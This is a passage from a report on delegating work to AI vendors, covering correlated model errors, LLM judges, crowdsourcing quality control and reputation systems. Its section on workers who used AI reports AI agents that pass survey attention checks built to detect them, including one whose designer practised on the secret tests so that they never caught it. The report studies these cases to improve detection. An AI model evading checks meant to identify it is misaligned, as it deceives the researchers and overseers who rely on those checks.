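The correlation φ is 0 if two models' errors are independent and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same items. If models from two vendors each misjudge 100 of 1,000 certificates, both would be wrong on about 10 of them with independent errors, and on 46 with a correlation of 0.4.

The effective number of independent votes turns this correlation into a panel size. The average of *n* independent votes has variance *v*/*n*, where *v* is the variance of one vote. If *k* votes have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the variance of their average is *v*(1 + (*k* − 1)φ)/*k*. The two variances are equal when

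*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Three models with a correlation (φ) of 0.4 are equivalent to 1.67 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation can't raise that number above 1/φ, which is 2.5.

To see what this does to accuracy, suppose three models each judge 90% of certificates correctly. For 40% of certificates they all rely on the same source, so they are all right or all wrong together. For the rest, they err independently. This produces a correlation of 0.4, and the majority is right with probability

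0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.972 = 0.943

A majority vote of independent models would be right 97.2% of the time, so the shared source roughly doubles the majority's error rate, from 2.8% to 5.7%. Adding more models could not bring the error rate below 4%, because the source is wrong for a tenth of the certificates that depend on it.

The correlation alone doesn't determine how accurate a majority vote will be. A formula in Zhang's *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) assumes that items vary gradually in how hard they are for every model. For the same accuracy and correlation, the formula gives a majority accuracy of 91.9%, because cases where exactly two of the three models are wrong become more common.

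### Shared errors across hundreds of models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. On one, 71 models each answered 14,042 questions with four options. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the other, which covered 349 models and mostly used ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

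Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. Accurate models also shared more errors with each other, even when their companies and architectures differed. On the four-option leaderboard, coming from the same company added about 2 percentage points to the matching rate, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy added more than 5.

Models can easily share more errors than random picks would produce, because some wrong options would tempt almost anyone. Mistakes in the answer key could also explain part of the accuracy effect, since two good models that both give the true answer would count as sharing an error. Unlike a mistake in the answer key, a tempting mistake is still a problem for the purchasing agent, whatever makes it tempting.

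### Nine judges worth about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) calculated the effective number of votes for a panel of nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and their most common label counted as correct.

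The average correlation between two judges was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Panels of five were equivalent to 1.96, and no panel with this correlation could exceed 2.6, however large. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. The majority was right on 72.0% of pairs and the best single judge on 71.8%. Kohli calculates that if judges with the same individual error patterns had voted independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%.

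The judges agreed unanimously on 319 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of them. If they had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A purchasing agent that didn't check rows on which nine models agreed could miss many errors.

Two other sets of sentences and a test where judges chose the better of two answers gave similar results, with 2.0 to 2.5 effective votes. In all three, the best judge beat the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more correlated. Giving more weight to the accurate judges raised the panel's accuracy on the original pairs by only 0.2 percentage points. Keeping one judge per company didn't help either, since the two most correlated judges, Claude and Gemini, came from different companies. Their correlation was 0.60, compared with 0.44 for the two OpenAI models.

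For comparison, Kohli randomly drew ten human labels for each pair and estimated that ten people are worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, depending on the dataset. This implies an average correlation between people of about 0.08 to 0.16. The comparison somewhat favours people because their majority defines the correct answer, so a reading that the models share but most people reject counts as a shared error. Random slips also make people's errors less correlated without making them better judges.

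Ambiguous sentences explain only part of the result. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes.

Other tasks have produced correlations at least as high. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested rough estimates of unknown quantities and found a correlation of 0.59, which means 30 answers from different models are worth only 1.65 independent ones. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3, though that range comes from earlier research on other questions.

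Zhang found a correlation of 0.96 among three models that recommended shares, so together they are worth 1.03 independent votes. This is an extreme case, because the models unanimously recommended buying about 97% of the time in calm markets, and models that give the same advice are right or wrong together.

### A vote that lost to its best member

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 90.5% correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

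The vote lost partly because of shared errors and partly because it gave the weakest model, which scored 57.7%, the same weight as the strongest. The models averaged 74.6%, and the vote beat that by almost ten percentage points. But if 15 models with that average accuracy had erred independently, their majority would have been right about 98% of the time.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on competition mathematics, and all 67 failed on 17 of the 330 problems, or 5.2%. Neither a vote among the models nor a program that picked the most suitable model for each problem could have scored above 94.8%. The correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2% of problems, so testing vendors in pairs can understate the risk that every one of them is wrong. With only 17 such problems, though, the true rate could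 be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and a few errors in the answer key would make the models look worse than they are.

### Where shared errors may come from

Shared training data is an obvious possible cause, because different companies train their models on much of the same public web. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) notes that large text collections contain many factual errors that models can reproduce, although later training removes some common misconceptions. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four model families described 300 writing systems and made errors of nearly the same size in the same directions. This is consistent with a common source, but the study observed finished models without varying their training data.

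Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, could also pass errors between companies. *ErrOPD* (2026) tested this by training "teacher" models to make a particular mistake, such as ending a list after the seventh item. One teacher made the mistake in 2.25% of its outputs. When the training penalised student models for missing anything the teacher did, they made the mistake at up to two thirds of the teacher's rate. When it instead penalised them for producing things the teacher rarely would, none of their 6,400 outputs contained it.

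Distillation can therefore spread errors, but the experiment can't show how many of the mistakes that commercial models share come from distillation. Outsiders often don't know how models are related. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong, but the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

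Companies also tune their models for the same benchmarks, so the models may learn the same shortcuts. The evidence is only indirect. When Manrique and colleagues grouped models by how often they chose the same option, the groups reflected ability more than vendor. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5. Tuning for the same benchmarks could cause this, but accurate models also agree because they choose the right option more often.

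There is better evidence that ambiguous questions cause some of the shared mistakes. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested 41 models on sorting user requests into categories. Models of all sizes and from different makers confused requests to play music with questions about music, which suggests that the categories overlap. In *Stands to Reason* (2025), human annotators found that many of the larger models' supposed errors were on examples with wrong or ambiguous labels. The ten hardest Colombian questions included two about a document the models had never received and one with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

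Ambiguity is the easiest of these causes for a delegator to remove. The purchasing agent can define "address" and attach any document the task depends on, but it can't change how vendors train their models.

### When one model judges another's work

Suppose the purchasing agent has a language model judge whether a remote agent correctly marked certificates as valid or expired. The remote agent is wrong on 10% of them, and the judge would also be wrong on 10% if it did the work itself. If their errors were independent, the judge would catch 90% of the remote agent's errors. If their errors had a correlation of 0.4, both would be wrong on 4.6% of certificates, so the judge would miss 46% of the remote agent's errors and catch only 54%.

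Kim and colleagues found this effect when they used one model's answers to grade other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. Judges also understated the accuracy of models better than themselves. Some judges overstated accuracy more for models from their own company.

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that models tend to favour solutions that resemble their own reasoning. As models became stronger, they got worse at checking their own work and better at checking work from other model families. This suggests using a judge from a different family than the remote agent's model, but the purchasing agent can do this only if it knows which model the remote agent uses.

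*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this advice on 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written and then seeded with 150 errors. Two reviews by the same Claude model, each in a fresh session, found 64 of the errors (42.7%). One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 (56.7%). But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a stronger reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small model from another company, did no better than Claude.

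The experiment was small, and a program matched comments to errors without anyone checking the matches. The mixed pair's 56.7% was also the best of several runs, the lowest of which was 44.7%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why changing the family may help so little. If two judges accept false claims at rates *e*₁ and *e*₂, the share of false claims that both accept is

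*e*₁*e*₂ + φ√(*e*₁(1 − *e*₁)*e*₂(1 − *e*₂))

How often two judges accept the same false claim depends on their individual error rates and on the correlation between their errors. Across pairs of open models, both judges accepted 13.3% of false claims on average. The error rates alone accounted for 9.3 percentage points of this, and the correlation for the other 4. When Gorbett and colleagues read verdicts from the models' internal activity instead of their answers, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Another way of reading the activity showed no improvement. A more accurate judge may therefore help more than one from a different company.

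They also propose a way to detect shared errors without knowing the right answers. The purchasing agent could ask two judges separately about the claims "this certificate is valid" and "this certificate has expired". If both judges accept both claims, they share an error. In tests on written answers, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. In the rest, at least one judge accepted only the false claim, which looks the same as a correct verdict.

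Some judging tasks produce less similar errors. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 check agents' work against lists of requirements. Their errors overlapped by only 16% for research reports and 21% for coding. Some of the difference came from strictness, as GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions in coding tasks as requirements. A second judge could catch such errors if the order makes clear which conditions are optional.

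Giving the judge evidence may help more than adding another judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), every judge with the source document scored at least 77.5%, and no judge without it scored above 58.7%. These scores are balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on good and bad items, where guessing gives 50%. The purchasing agent should therefore look up each supplier's register page itself and give it to the judge, rather than rely on the judge's memory.

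### Choosing models that fail differently

*Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) proves that if models' errors are independent, the best panel of a given size consists of the most accurate models. It also gives a medical example in which the errors were correlated. A panel of GPT models with an average accuracy of 81% got the question wrong because most of them made the same mistake, while a panel of models from four companies, averaging 72%, got it right. The paper's method builds a panel by repeatedly adding the model that contributes the most new information, but measuring that contribution requires questions with known answers.

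Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, looked for models that differ from one another without using questions with known answers. They collected responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and compressed the responses of each pair of models, as in a zip file. Two responses share patterns if they take up much less space compressed together than separately. Tieman and Markou then removed the effects of length and character frequency, leaving a measure of how similarly the models arrange their text.

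Tieman and Markou used this measure to pick the 200 most varied groups of five models, and compared them with equally capable groups on ten benchmarks. When each group answered by majority vote, the varied groups got 11.4 of every 100 questions wrong and the others 12.7, a reduction of about 10%. Choosing models whose responses differed in meaning helped less. The effect is modest, perhaps because all 38 models are quite similar. Tieman and Markou suspect this similarity comes from similar training data and methods, and possibly from distillation.

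The purchasing agent can also measure the correlation on its own task. It could send several vendors the same 200 or so rows whose answers it already knows, compare their errors and calculate the effective number of votes. Kohli's estimates stabilized at about that many items. If the vendors rarely make mistakes, the agent would need many more rows to see which mistakes they share.

### Why voting still helped the programs

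These results may seem to conflict with the interceptor experiment by Ron and colleagues, in which voting helped even though the programs shared many failures. The table compares that result with the two largest panels described here. The bottom row shows failures per million inputs.

| Test | Average member | Majority vote | Best member | Vote if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence pairs, nine judges | 67.5% right | 72.0% right | 71.8% right | about 94% right |
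| Colombian law, 15 models | 74.6% right | 84.3% right | 90.5% right | about 98% right |
| Interceptor program, groups of three | 387 failures | 131 failures | 0 failures | about 0.3 failures |

In every row, voting did better than the average member but far worse than it would have if the members' errors were independent. It matched the best member only for the sentence pairs. Voting corrects an error whenever most of the panel doesn't share it, so it can help even when errors are highly correlated. It helped the programs most, largely because it could overrule the one program that failed far more often than the rest.

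Whether to pay for a vote therefore depends on what the purchasing agent knows about the vendors. If trial rows show that one vendor is clearly the most accurate, hiring it alone and spending the rest of the budget on checks is probably better than averaging its answers with those of weaker vendors. If the agent can't tell which vendor is most accurate, a vote at least keeps it from relying entirely on the worst one.

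## Quality control in crowdsourced work

Buyers of crowdsourced work, small paid tasks that strangers do online, have long had to tell good workers from bad without watching them. The best-studied marketplace is Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), where people earned a few cents for jobs such as labelling a photograph. Amazon closed it on September 30, 2026, after 21 years (The Next Web, *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI*, 2026). A buyer, or requester, normally saw a worker's ID and answers but not how the worker reached them.

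### Known-answer questions

A requester can include questions it already knows the answers to and grade each worker on those. Suppose the purchasing agent pays people to mark certificates as valid or expired. It includes ten certificates that it has already confirmed by phone, and drops any worker who gets more than two of them wrong. A careful worker who is right 95% of the time passes this test 98.8% of the time, and one who tosses a coin passes 5.5% of the time. The test needs a balance of valid and expired certificates, because if nine of the ten are valid, a worker who marks everything "valid" without looking makes only one mistake and passes.

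*The challenge of variable effort crowdsourcing and how visible gold can help* describes experiments with known-answer questions that give workers feedback. Testing workers both at the start and regularly afterwards kept quality higher than doing only one. Warnings and bonuses helped further.

Unlike a spot check, a known-answer question takes effort only once, because the requester can reuse it for every worker. But reuse also lets workers recognise it. In *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control*, Checco, Bates and Demartini built a browser plug-in that pools information from colluding workers and flags probable test questions. In their experiment, workers spent more time on the flagged questions but didn't neglect the others, so overall quality rose. A vendor that wants to save money might neglect the others. The purchasing agent can use rows it has confirmed in spot checks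 as new known-answer questions in later orders, and retire each after a few uses.

### Asking several workers

Requesters also gave the same question to several workers, which researchers call repeated labelling. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, calculated when this pays. If 2*N* + 1 workers answer a yes-or-no question independently and each is right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

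*q* = Σ C(2*N* + 1, *i*) *p*^(2*N* + 1 − *i*) (1 − *p*)^*i*, summed from *i* = 0 to *N*

where *i* is the number of wrong answers. With workers who are right 70% of the time, three votes raise accuracy to 78.4% and eleven raise it to 92.2%. With workers who are right 90% of the time, as in the example of Condorcet's theorem, going from three votes to eleven adds less than three percentage points.

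Workers also differ in skill. If three workers are right with probabilities *p* − *d*, *p* and *p* + *d*, the majority is right with probability

3*p*² − 2*p*³ + (2*p* − 1)*d*²

When three workers have accuracies of 75%, 80% and 85%, their majority vote is correct 89.8% of the time, which is better than the best worker. When the accuracies are 65%, 80% and 95%, the majority vote is correct only 91% of the time. The requester would then do better to use the best worker alone, but it is difficult to know which worker is best.

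Sheng and colleagues also found that extra labels usually help more when given to carefully chosen items than when spread evenly. A requester learns more from a third label on a certificate where two workers disagree than from a thirteenth on one where twelve agree. Their experiments simulated workers' mistakes by flipping correct labels at random, so the errors were independent of one another.

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

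A requester can estimate each worker's accuracy without knowing any of the answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, developed a method for doing this with patient records. It works as follows:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as a first guess.
2. Use these guesses to estimate how often each worker gives each answer when the truth is "valid" and when it is "expired".
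3. Use those rates to recalculate the probability that each item is valid or expired.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the probabilities settle.

Suppose three workers check five certificates:

| Certificate | Worker A | Worker B | Worker C | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| 2 | valid | valid | valid | valid |
| 3 | expired | expired | valid | expired |
| 4 | expired | valid | expired | expired |
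| 5 | expired | valid | valid | valid |

If the majority is right, two certificates have expired. A caught both, while B and C caught one each. A also marked one of the three valid certificates as expired, which B and C never did. For certificate 5, the method multiplies the share of certificates with each status by the chances that A would say "expired", B "valid" and C "valid":

- if it has expired: 2/5 × 1 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.1
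- if it is valid: 3/5 × 1/3 × 1 × 1 = 0.2

The probability that certificate 5 has expired is therefore 0.1/0.3, or 33%. In the next round, it counts as one third expired when the method estimates the workers' error rates. This makes A look more accurate and B and C less so, and the probability rises to 53%, then 67%, then 76%, and eventually approaches 100%. The other four answers don't change. The method's answer for certificate 5 differs from the majority's because B and C had each missed an expired certificate that A caught. Five certificates are far too few to justify such confidence, since A may have made a mistake on the last one.

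The method helps most when workers differ a lot in accuracy. In *Modeling Annotator Reliability and Label Noise (Part II)*, Zhao (2026) varied the accuracy of one of four workers in a teaching simulation with 80 items. The method got one more item right than majority voting when that worker was right 70% of the time, and ten more when the worker was right only 10% of the time.

The method also exposed a real cheat on MTurk. In *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk*, Ipeirotis (2011) had ten workers rate websites from "general audience" to "porn". One of them rated an estimated 99% of the porn sites as "general audience".

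A plain error rate could have missed this worker. If 85% of sites are suitable for everyone, a worker who gives every site that rating is wrong on only 15%, while an honest worker who is right on 80% of each kind is wrong on 20%. The head of an advertising company rated most sites one step too strictly and would have been wrong on 73% of a typical mix, but those errors were so consistent that a requester could reverse most of them. Ipeirotis therefore judged workers by how much uncertainty remained after such corrections. He also proposed paying less for weaker work instead of blocking everyone below a threshold, because a threshold gives good workers no reason to exceed it and excludes mediocre workers whose answers still help in a vote.

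### What an approval rate measures

A simpler way to screen workers was by approval rate, the share of a worker's past tasks that requesters had accepted. According to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *FAQs*, Amazon left this decision to the requester, and tasks a worker returned unfinished didn't affect the worker's rating. If the requester did nothing for 30 days, the system approved the work automatically, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). Unchecked work therefore counted as good. If requesters had inspected only 2% of tasks, a worker who gave only bad answers would still have had a 98% approval rate.

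*A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) shows that a high approval rate could mean little. In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin ran the same five-minute survey on MTurk and on Prolific, a rival platform, and admitted only people with approval rates above 98%. They flagged 8% of respondents on Prolific and 83.7% on MTurk for repeatedly copying and pasting text in a way that suggested a language model, or for admitting they had used one. They couldn't confirm who had used a model, but errors in their method are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

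About 41% of the MTurk respondents had closely related internet addresses, which may mean they were working together or one person held several accounts. *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. Anyone who bought an ID presumably also got its approval rate, which is a danger for any public rating system.

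### Paying for honest reports when nobody knows the truth

A requester can also try to make honest answers the most profitable ones. Rewarding workers for agreeing, as in the consensus games described earlier, doesn't always do this. Suppose 10% of certificates have expired and each worker reads a certificate correctly 80% of the time. A worker who reads "expired" should expect a second worker to say "valid" 62% of the time, because most certificates are valid. If the two earn a fixed sum for matching, the first worker earns more on average by saying "valid" too.

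Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, scores a report by how well it predicts another worker's report. In one simple version, a match pays more if the answer is rare. Honest workers in this example would say "expired" 26% of the time. A match on "expired" therefore pays 1/0.26, or 3.85 cents, and a match on "valid" pays 1/0.74, or 1.35 cents. If the second worker is honest, the first can expect:

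| What the worker reads | Pay for saying "expired" | Pay for saying "valid" |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 1.48 cents | 0.83 cents |
| Valid | 0.83 cents | 1.06 cents |

Honesty pays best in both cases, but an honest worker earns only 1.17 cents on average, compared with 1 cent for giving the same answer every time. If the effort of reading a certificate carefully costs the worker more than 0.17 cents, the requester has to scale up all the payments.

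Collusion defeats the scheme more easily. Two workers who always say "expired" earn 3.85 cents each per certificate. The requester can prevent this by calculating the frequencies from the answers it receives, because a match on an answer that everyone gives then pays only 1 cent. But the two could agree to say "expired" for 26% of companies, chosen by the first letter of the company's name. They would match every time and earn an average of 2 cents each per certificate without checking whether any had expired.

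Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, from 2004, asks workers for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores

log(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A separate score rewards accurate predictions. If 30% of workers say "expired" but they predicted 20% on average, "expired" scores 0.41. If they predicted 80% for "valid" and only 70% say it, "valid" scores −0.13.

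Prelec argues that workers treat their own reading as evidence of what others have read. Someone who reads "expired" will expect that answer to be more common than the group predicts, and so expects to score best by reporting it. Unlike the original form of peer prediction, this method doesn't require the requester to know in advance how common each answer should be. But it needs many respondents, and they can still collude.

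### Workers who used AI

Language models undermined these quality control methods because they let workers produce plausible answers without doing the task. Xu and Malkin cite an earlier estimate that 33% to 46% of MTurk workers used a language model for a summarising task.

Surveys often include attention checks, such as an instruction to select "disagree", to catch people who aren't reading. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the AI respondent typed 17 every time. Panda, Chona and colleagues (2026), in *The Race between Agentic AI Capabilities and Data Quality Control*, tested three open models small enough to run on a single computer, and all three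 passed the attention checks built into the survey pages in every run.

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, looked for tests that still detect AI agents. They tried twelve on agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, and kept the five that many agents but very few people failed. In the in-person group, 2.4% failed at least one of the five. On seven online platforms, the share of respondents who failed at least one ranged from 6% on Prolific, which wasn't significantly different from the in-person group, to 41% on a CloudResearch service that used MTurk. Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted text or looked up answers.

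The most effective of the five tests measured typing, including its speed, its rhythm and any unusual pasting. It therefore required some view of the work in progress, which a delegator who receives only a finished file doesn't have. Judging the text alone is harder. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) found in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* that existing detectors easily caught simple uses of AI but did little better than chance against agents that imitated a whole person.

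Keeping the tests secret also mattered. Independent experts built six agents without seeing the survey, and the tests caught all of them. The tests never caught a seventh agent, whose designer knew them and could practise on them. That agent cost $6.23 per survey to run, while the survey paid $1, so nobody would have used it to earn money. Cost may no longer be a deterrent if AI keeps getting cheaper.

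Researchers still disagreed about how much AI had spread through online surveys. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) object that passing one survey's checks is much easier than maintaining an account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of these researchers works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the low failure rate that Zhang and colleagues found on Prolific fits their argument.

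Blocking AI doesn't necessarily produce good work. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on MTurk, they found fewer signs of AI use, but 29% of the responses were irrelevant or as short as "yes" or "no". A fluent answer can also be worthless even if it passes every check. In *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026) give the example of an agent that answers a survey about a shampoo it has never used. Nothing in its answers would show that it hadn't used the shampoo.

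### Applying these methods to AI vendors

Known-answer questions should work better on AI vendors than they did on people, because testing an agent takes little time or money. Panda and colleagues completed 600 survey runs in about three hours on one computer. The purchasing agent could send a vendor 300 certificates whose status it already knows, far more than most crowd workers would have accepted as a test. If the vendor makes no mistakes and didn't recognise the test, its error rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence, by the rule of three.

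Methods that compare workers transfer less well, because many vendors may run the same few models, and even different models share errors. Suppose workers B and C in the Dawid-Skene example are vendors that run the same model and always give the same answer. Their two votes then decide every certificate. The method rates both as perfect and counts A as wrong whenever it disagrees, and further rounds will not correct this. Under peer prediction, the same two vendors would match every time and earn as much as the colluding workers, without communicating.

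Kohli tested the Dawid-Skene method on a panel of nine AI judges. On the original sentence pairs, it was right 70.7% of the time, compared with 72.0% for a simple majority vote. On a task with two possible answers, it did slightly better than the majority, at 89.5% to 88.7%. Errors shared by the judges were a bigger problem than how their votes were counted.

Some incentives that worked on people have no effect on software. Ipeirotis describes a scheme that punished bad answers with annoying delays, such as images that failed to load. Many spammers left and 15% began to submit good work, but automated accounts carried on as before. The purchasing agent therefore has to direct its incentives at the vendor rather than the software.

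A vendor's error rate can also change suddenly. Zhao points out that the Dawid-Skene method assumes fixed error rates, which an update to a language model can break. People's error rates also change as they tire or learn, but thousands of people don't all change at once. The purchasing agent should therefore include some known rows in every order, not just in a trial. With 20 known rows per order, a vendor that gets 2% of rows wrong will make two or more mistakes on them about 6% of the time. If an update raises its error rate to 10%, that rises to 61%, so the purchasing agent would probably notice within an order or two.

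## Vendor reputation and how ratings fail

The purchasing agent can use known rows in each order to keep track of a vendor it already uses, but it has to rely on other buyers' experience before it hires a new one. Tomašev and colleagues define reputation as the public, verifiable history of an agent's reliability, and trust as a private threshold that each delegator sets according to the task. A delegator can therefore respect a vendor's reputation and still refuse to give the vendor a risky job.

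Suppose a thorough check of a supplier table costs $20. If a bad table would waste $200 of staff time, the check is worth buying only if the chance of a bad table is above 10%. If the manufacturer will pay a $50,000 deposit based on the table, that threshold falls to 0.04%. By the rule of three, a vendor with 300 faultless jobs has a failure rate below about 1%, which is low enough to skip the check in the first case. To skip it in the second case, the manufacturer would need a vendor with about 7,500 faultless jobs.

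Tomašev and colleagues outline three designs for agent reputation:

- A ledger records the outcome of each task, its cost, whether the agent met the deadline and how the delegator judged the result. Nobody can alter the entries later.
- In a web of trust, other agents and organisations sign credentials for particular skills, such as translating legal documents. The agent has a portfolio of credentials instead of a single score.
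- Behavioural metrics score how the agent works, including how clear its reasoning is and whether it follows safety rules. An opaque agent doesn't show a delegator any of this.

### What a good name is worth to a vendor

Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, worked out when a seller will keep its promises even if no court enforces them. In their model, a seller can deliver poor goods once at the price of good ones, but then every buyer finds out and never pays it for high quality again. Let *m* be the seller's profit per period beyond what it could earn elsewhere, *g* the extra profit from cheating once, and *i* the interest rate per period. If cheating doesn't change how much it sells, honesty pays when

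*m* / *i* ≥ *g*

Suppose a vendor sells one supplier table per period and can save $300 by doing one badly. At an interest rate of 5% per period, it needs a profit of at least $15 a table to make honest work worthwhile, because $15 per period forever is worth $300 today. If competition has pushed the price down to cost, the vendor earns no profit and always gains by cheating. A delegator that always picks the cheapest vendor may therefore be picking the one with the least future profit to lose.

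Buyers pay more to sellers with a good reputation. Resnick, Zeckhauser and Swanson compared eBay sales under an established seller's identity with sales under new ones, and found that buyers would pay the established seller 8.1% more. But one or two negative ratings didn't change what buyers would pay a new seller, so the penalty for bad work may be weaker than the reward for a long record.

The model also assumes that buyers notice all cheating. If they notice only 16% of bad tables, as in the earlier audit example, it takes a profit of about $94 a table, instead of $15, to keep the vendor honest. Another assumption is that the vendor can't expand too much while it cheats. At 5% interest, no price is high enough to keep it honest if it can sell 21 times its usual volume before buyers find out. A factory would struggle to expand that fast, but an AI vendor might do it by running more copies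 of its agent.

### Ratings that rise faster than quality

*Reputation Inflation* (Filippas, Horton and Golden, 2020) studied a large online market where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of jobs with a perfect five-star rating rose from 33% to 85% in six years. Better work could explain some of this rise, so Filippas and colleagues looked for signs of satisfaction that employers had less reason to exaggerate.

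For a time, the market also asked employers for a private rating that neither the worker nor future employers would see. Private ratings fell while public ratings of the same jobs rose. Of the employers who said privately that they would definitely not hire the worker again, 28.4% gave four or more stars in public. Employers who called the work "terrible" in written comments gave it 1.4 stars on average in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. Filippas and colleagues used a model that predicts stars from comments to estimate that inflation caused more than half of the rise in public ratings.

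They think employers inflate the ratings they give to avoid harming the worker or provoking complaints. Once most workers have five stars, a four-star rating does damage, so employers become reluctant to give four as well. The market unintentionally tested this explanation when, after ten months, it began to publish averages of the private ratings in batches that hid who had given which score. Private ratings immediately started to rise, although the comments changed little. Since workers generally couldn't tell who had rated them poorly, fear of retaliation is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise.

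AI delegators may inflate ratings less than people do, because sympathy for a vendor doesn't affect a grade set by a fixed rule. But the company behind the delegator may want generous ratings to stay on good terms with a useful vendor. The purchasing agent can allow for inflation by comparing a vendor's rating with those other vendors received in the same months, instead of relying on the number of stars.

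### Missing complaints and unnoticed faults

Unhappy buyers often leave no rating. Nosko and Tadelis (2015) found that the median eBay seller had 100% positive ratings and even a seller at the tenth percentile had 98.21%. They proposed dividing a seller's positive ratings by all of the seller's sales, so that a sale without a rating lowers the seller's score.

Suppose 60% of satisfied buyers leave a rating but only 20% of dissatisfied ones do. A vendor that does 2% of its jobs badly gets 99.3% positive ratings, and one that does 10% badly gets 96.4%. The second vendor does bad work five times as often, but its rating is only about three percentage points lower. Nosko and Tadelis propose dividing positive ratings by all jobs, which would give scores of 58.8% and 54%. The gap is wider, but a vendor could also score badly just because its customers rarely rate anyone.

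A fault that the buyer doesn't notice does more damage to the record than a missing complaint, because the buyer may leave a good rating. Most ratings of delegated work come from outcome checks, so they have the same blind spots. Suppose buyers use a check that passes 95% of good tables and 30% of tables with ordinary mistakes, and rate each vendor by its pass rate:

| Vendor | Good tables | Bad tables | Fault in the bad tables | Pass rate |
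|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 10% | Ordinary mistakes | 88.5% |
| B | 80% | 20% | Errors copied from the register that buyers check against | 96% |

Vendor B does twice as much bad work but gets the better score, because the check passes all of its bad tables and wrongly rejects some good ones. Ten thousand more ratings would only make the scores of 88.5% and 96% more precise. The same problem occurs when many buyers use the same AI judge, or judges with correlated errors.

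*Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) models an online marketplace in which harm and complaints are separate quantities. Harm depends on how many of a vendor's claims are invented and how many buyers see them, and a better reputation brings more buyers. The marketplace observes only complaints, a few of which come from satisfied customers. A fault that buyers don't notice draws no complaints, so the vendor's score rises and more buyers are exposed to the same fault.

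### New names and crowds of false ones

A vendor with a bad record can escape it by opening a new account. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) analyses this as a repeated game between strangers. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2 while the victim loses 1, and if both cheat, they earn nothing. When names are permanent, players can punish anyone who has cheated, so everyone does best by cooperating. But if players can change names freely, a cheat can take the 2 and return looking like a newcomer.

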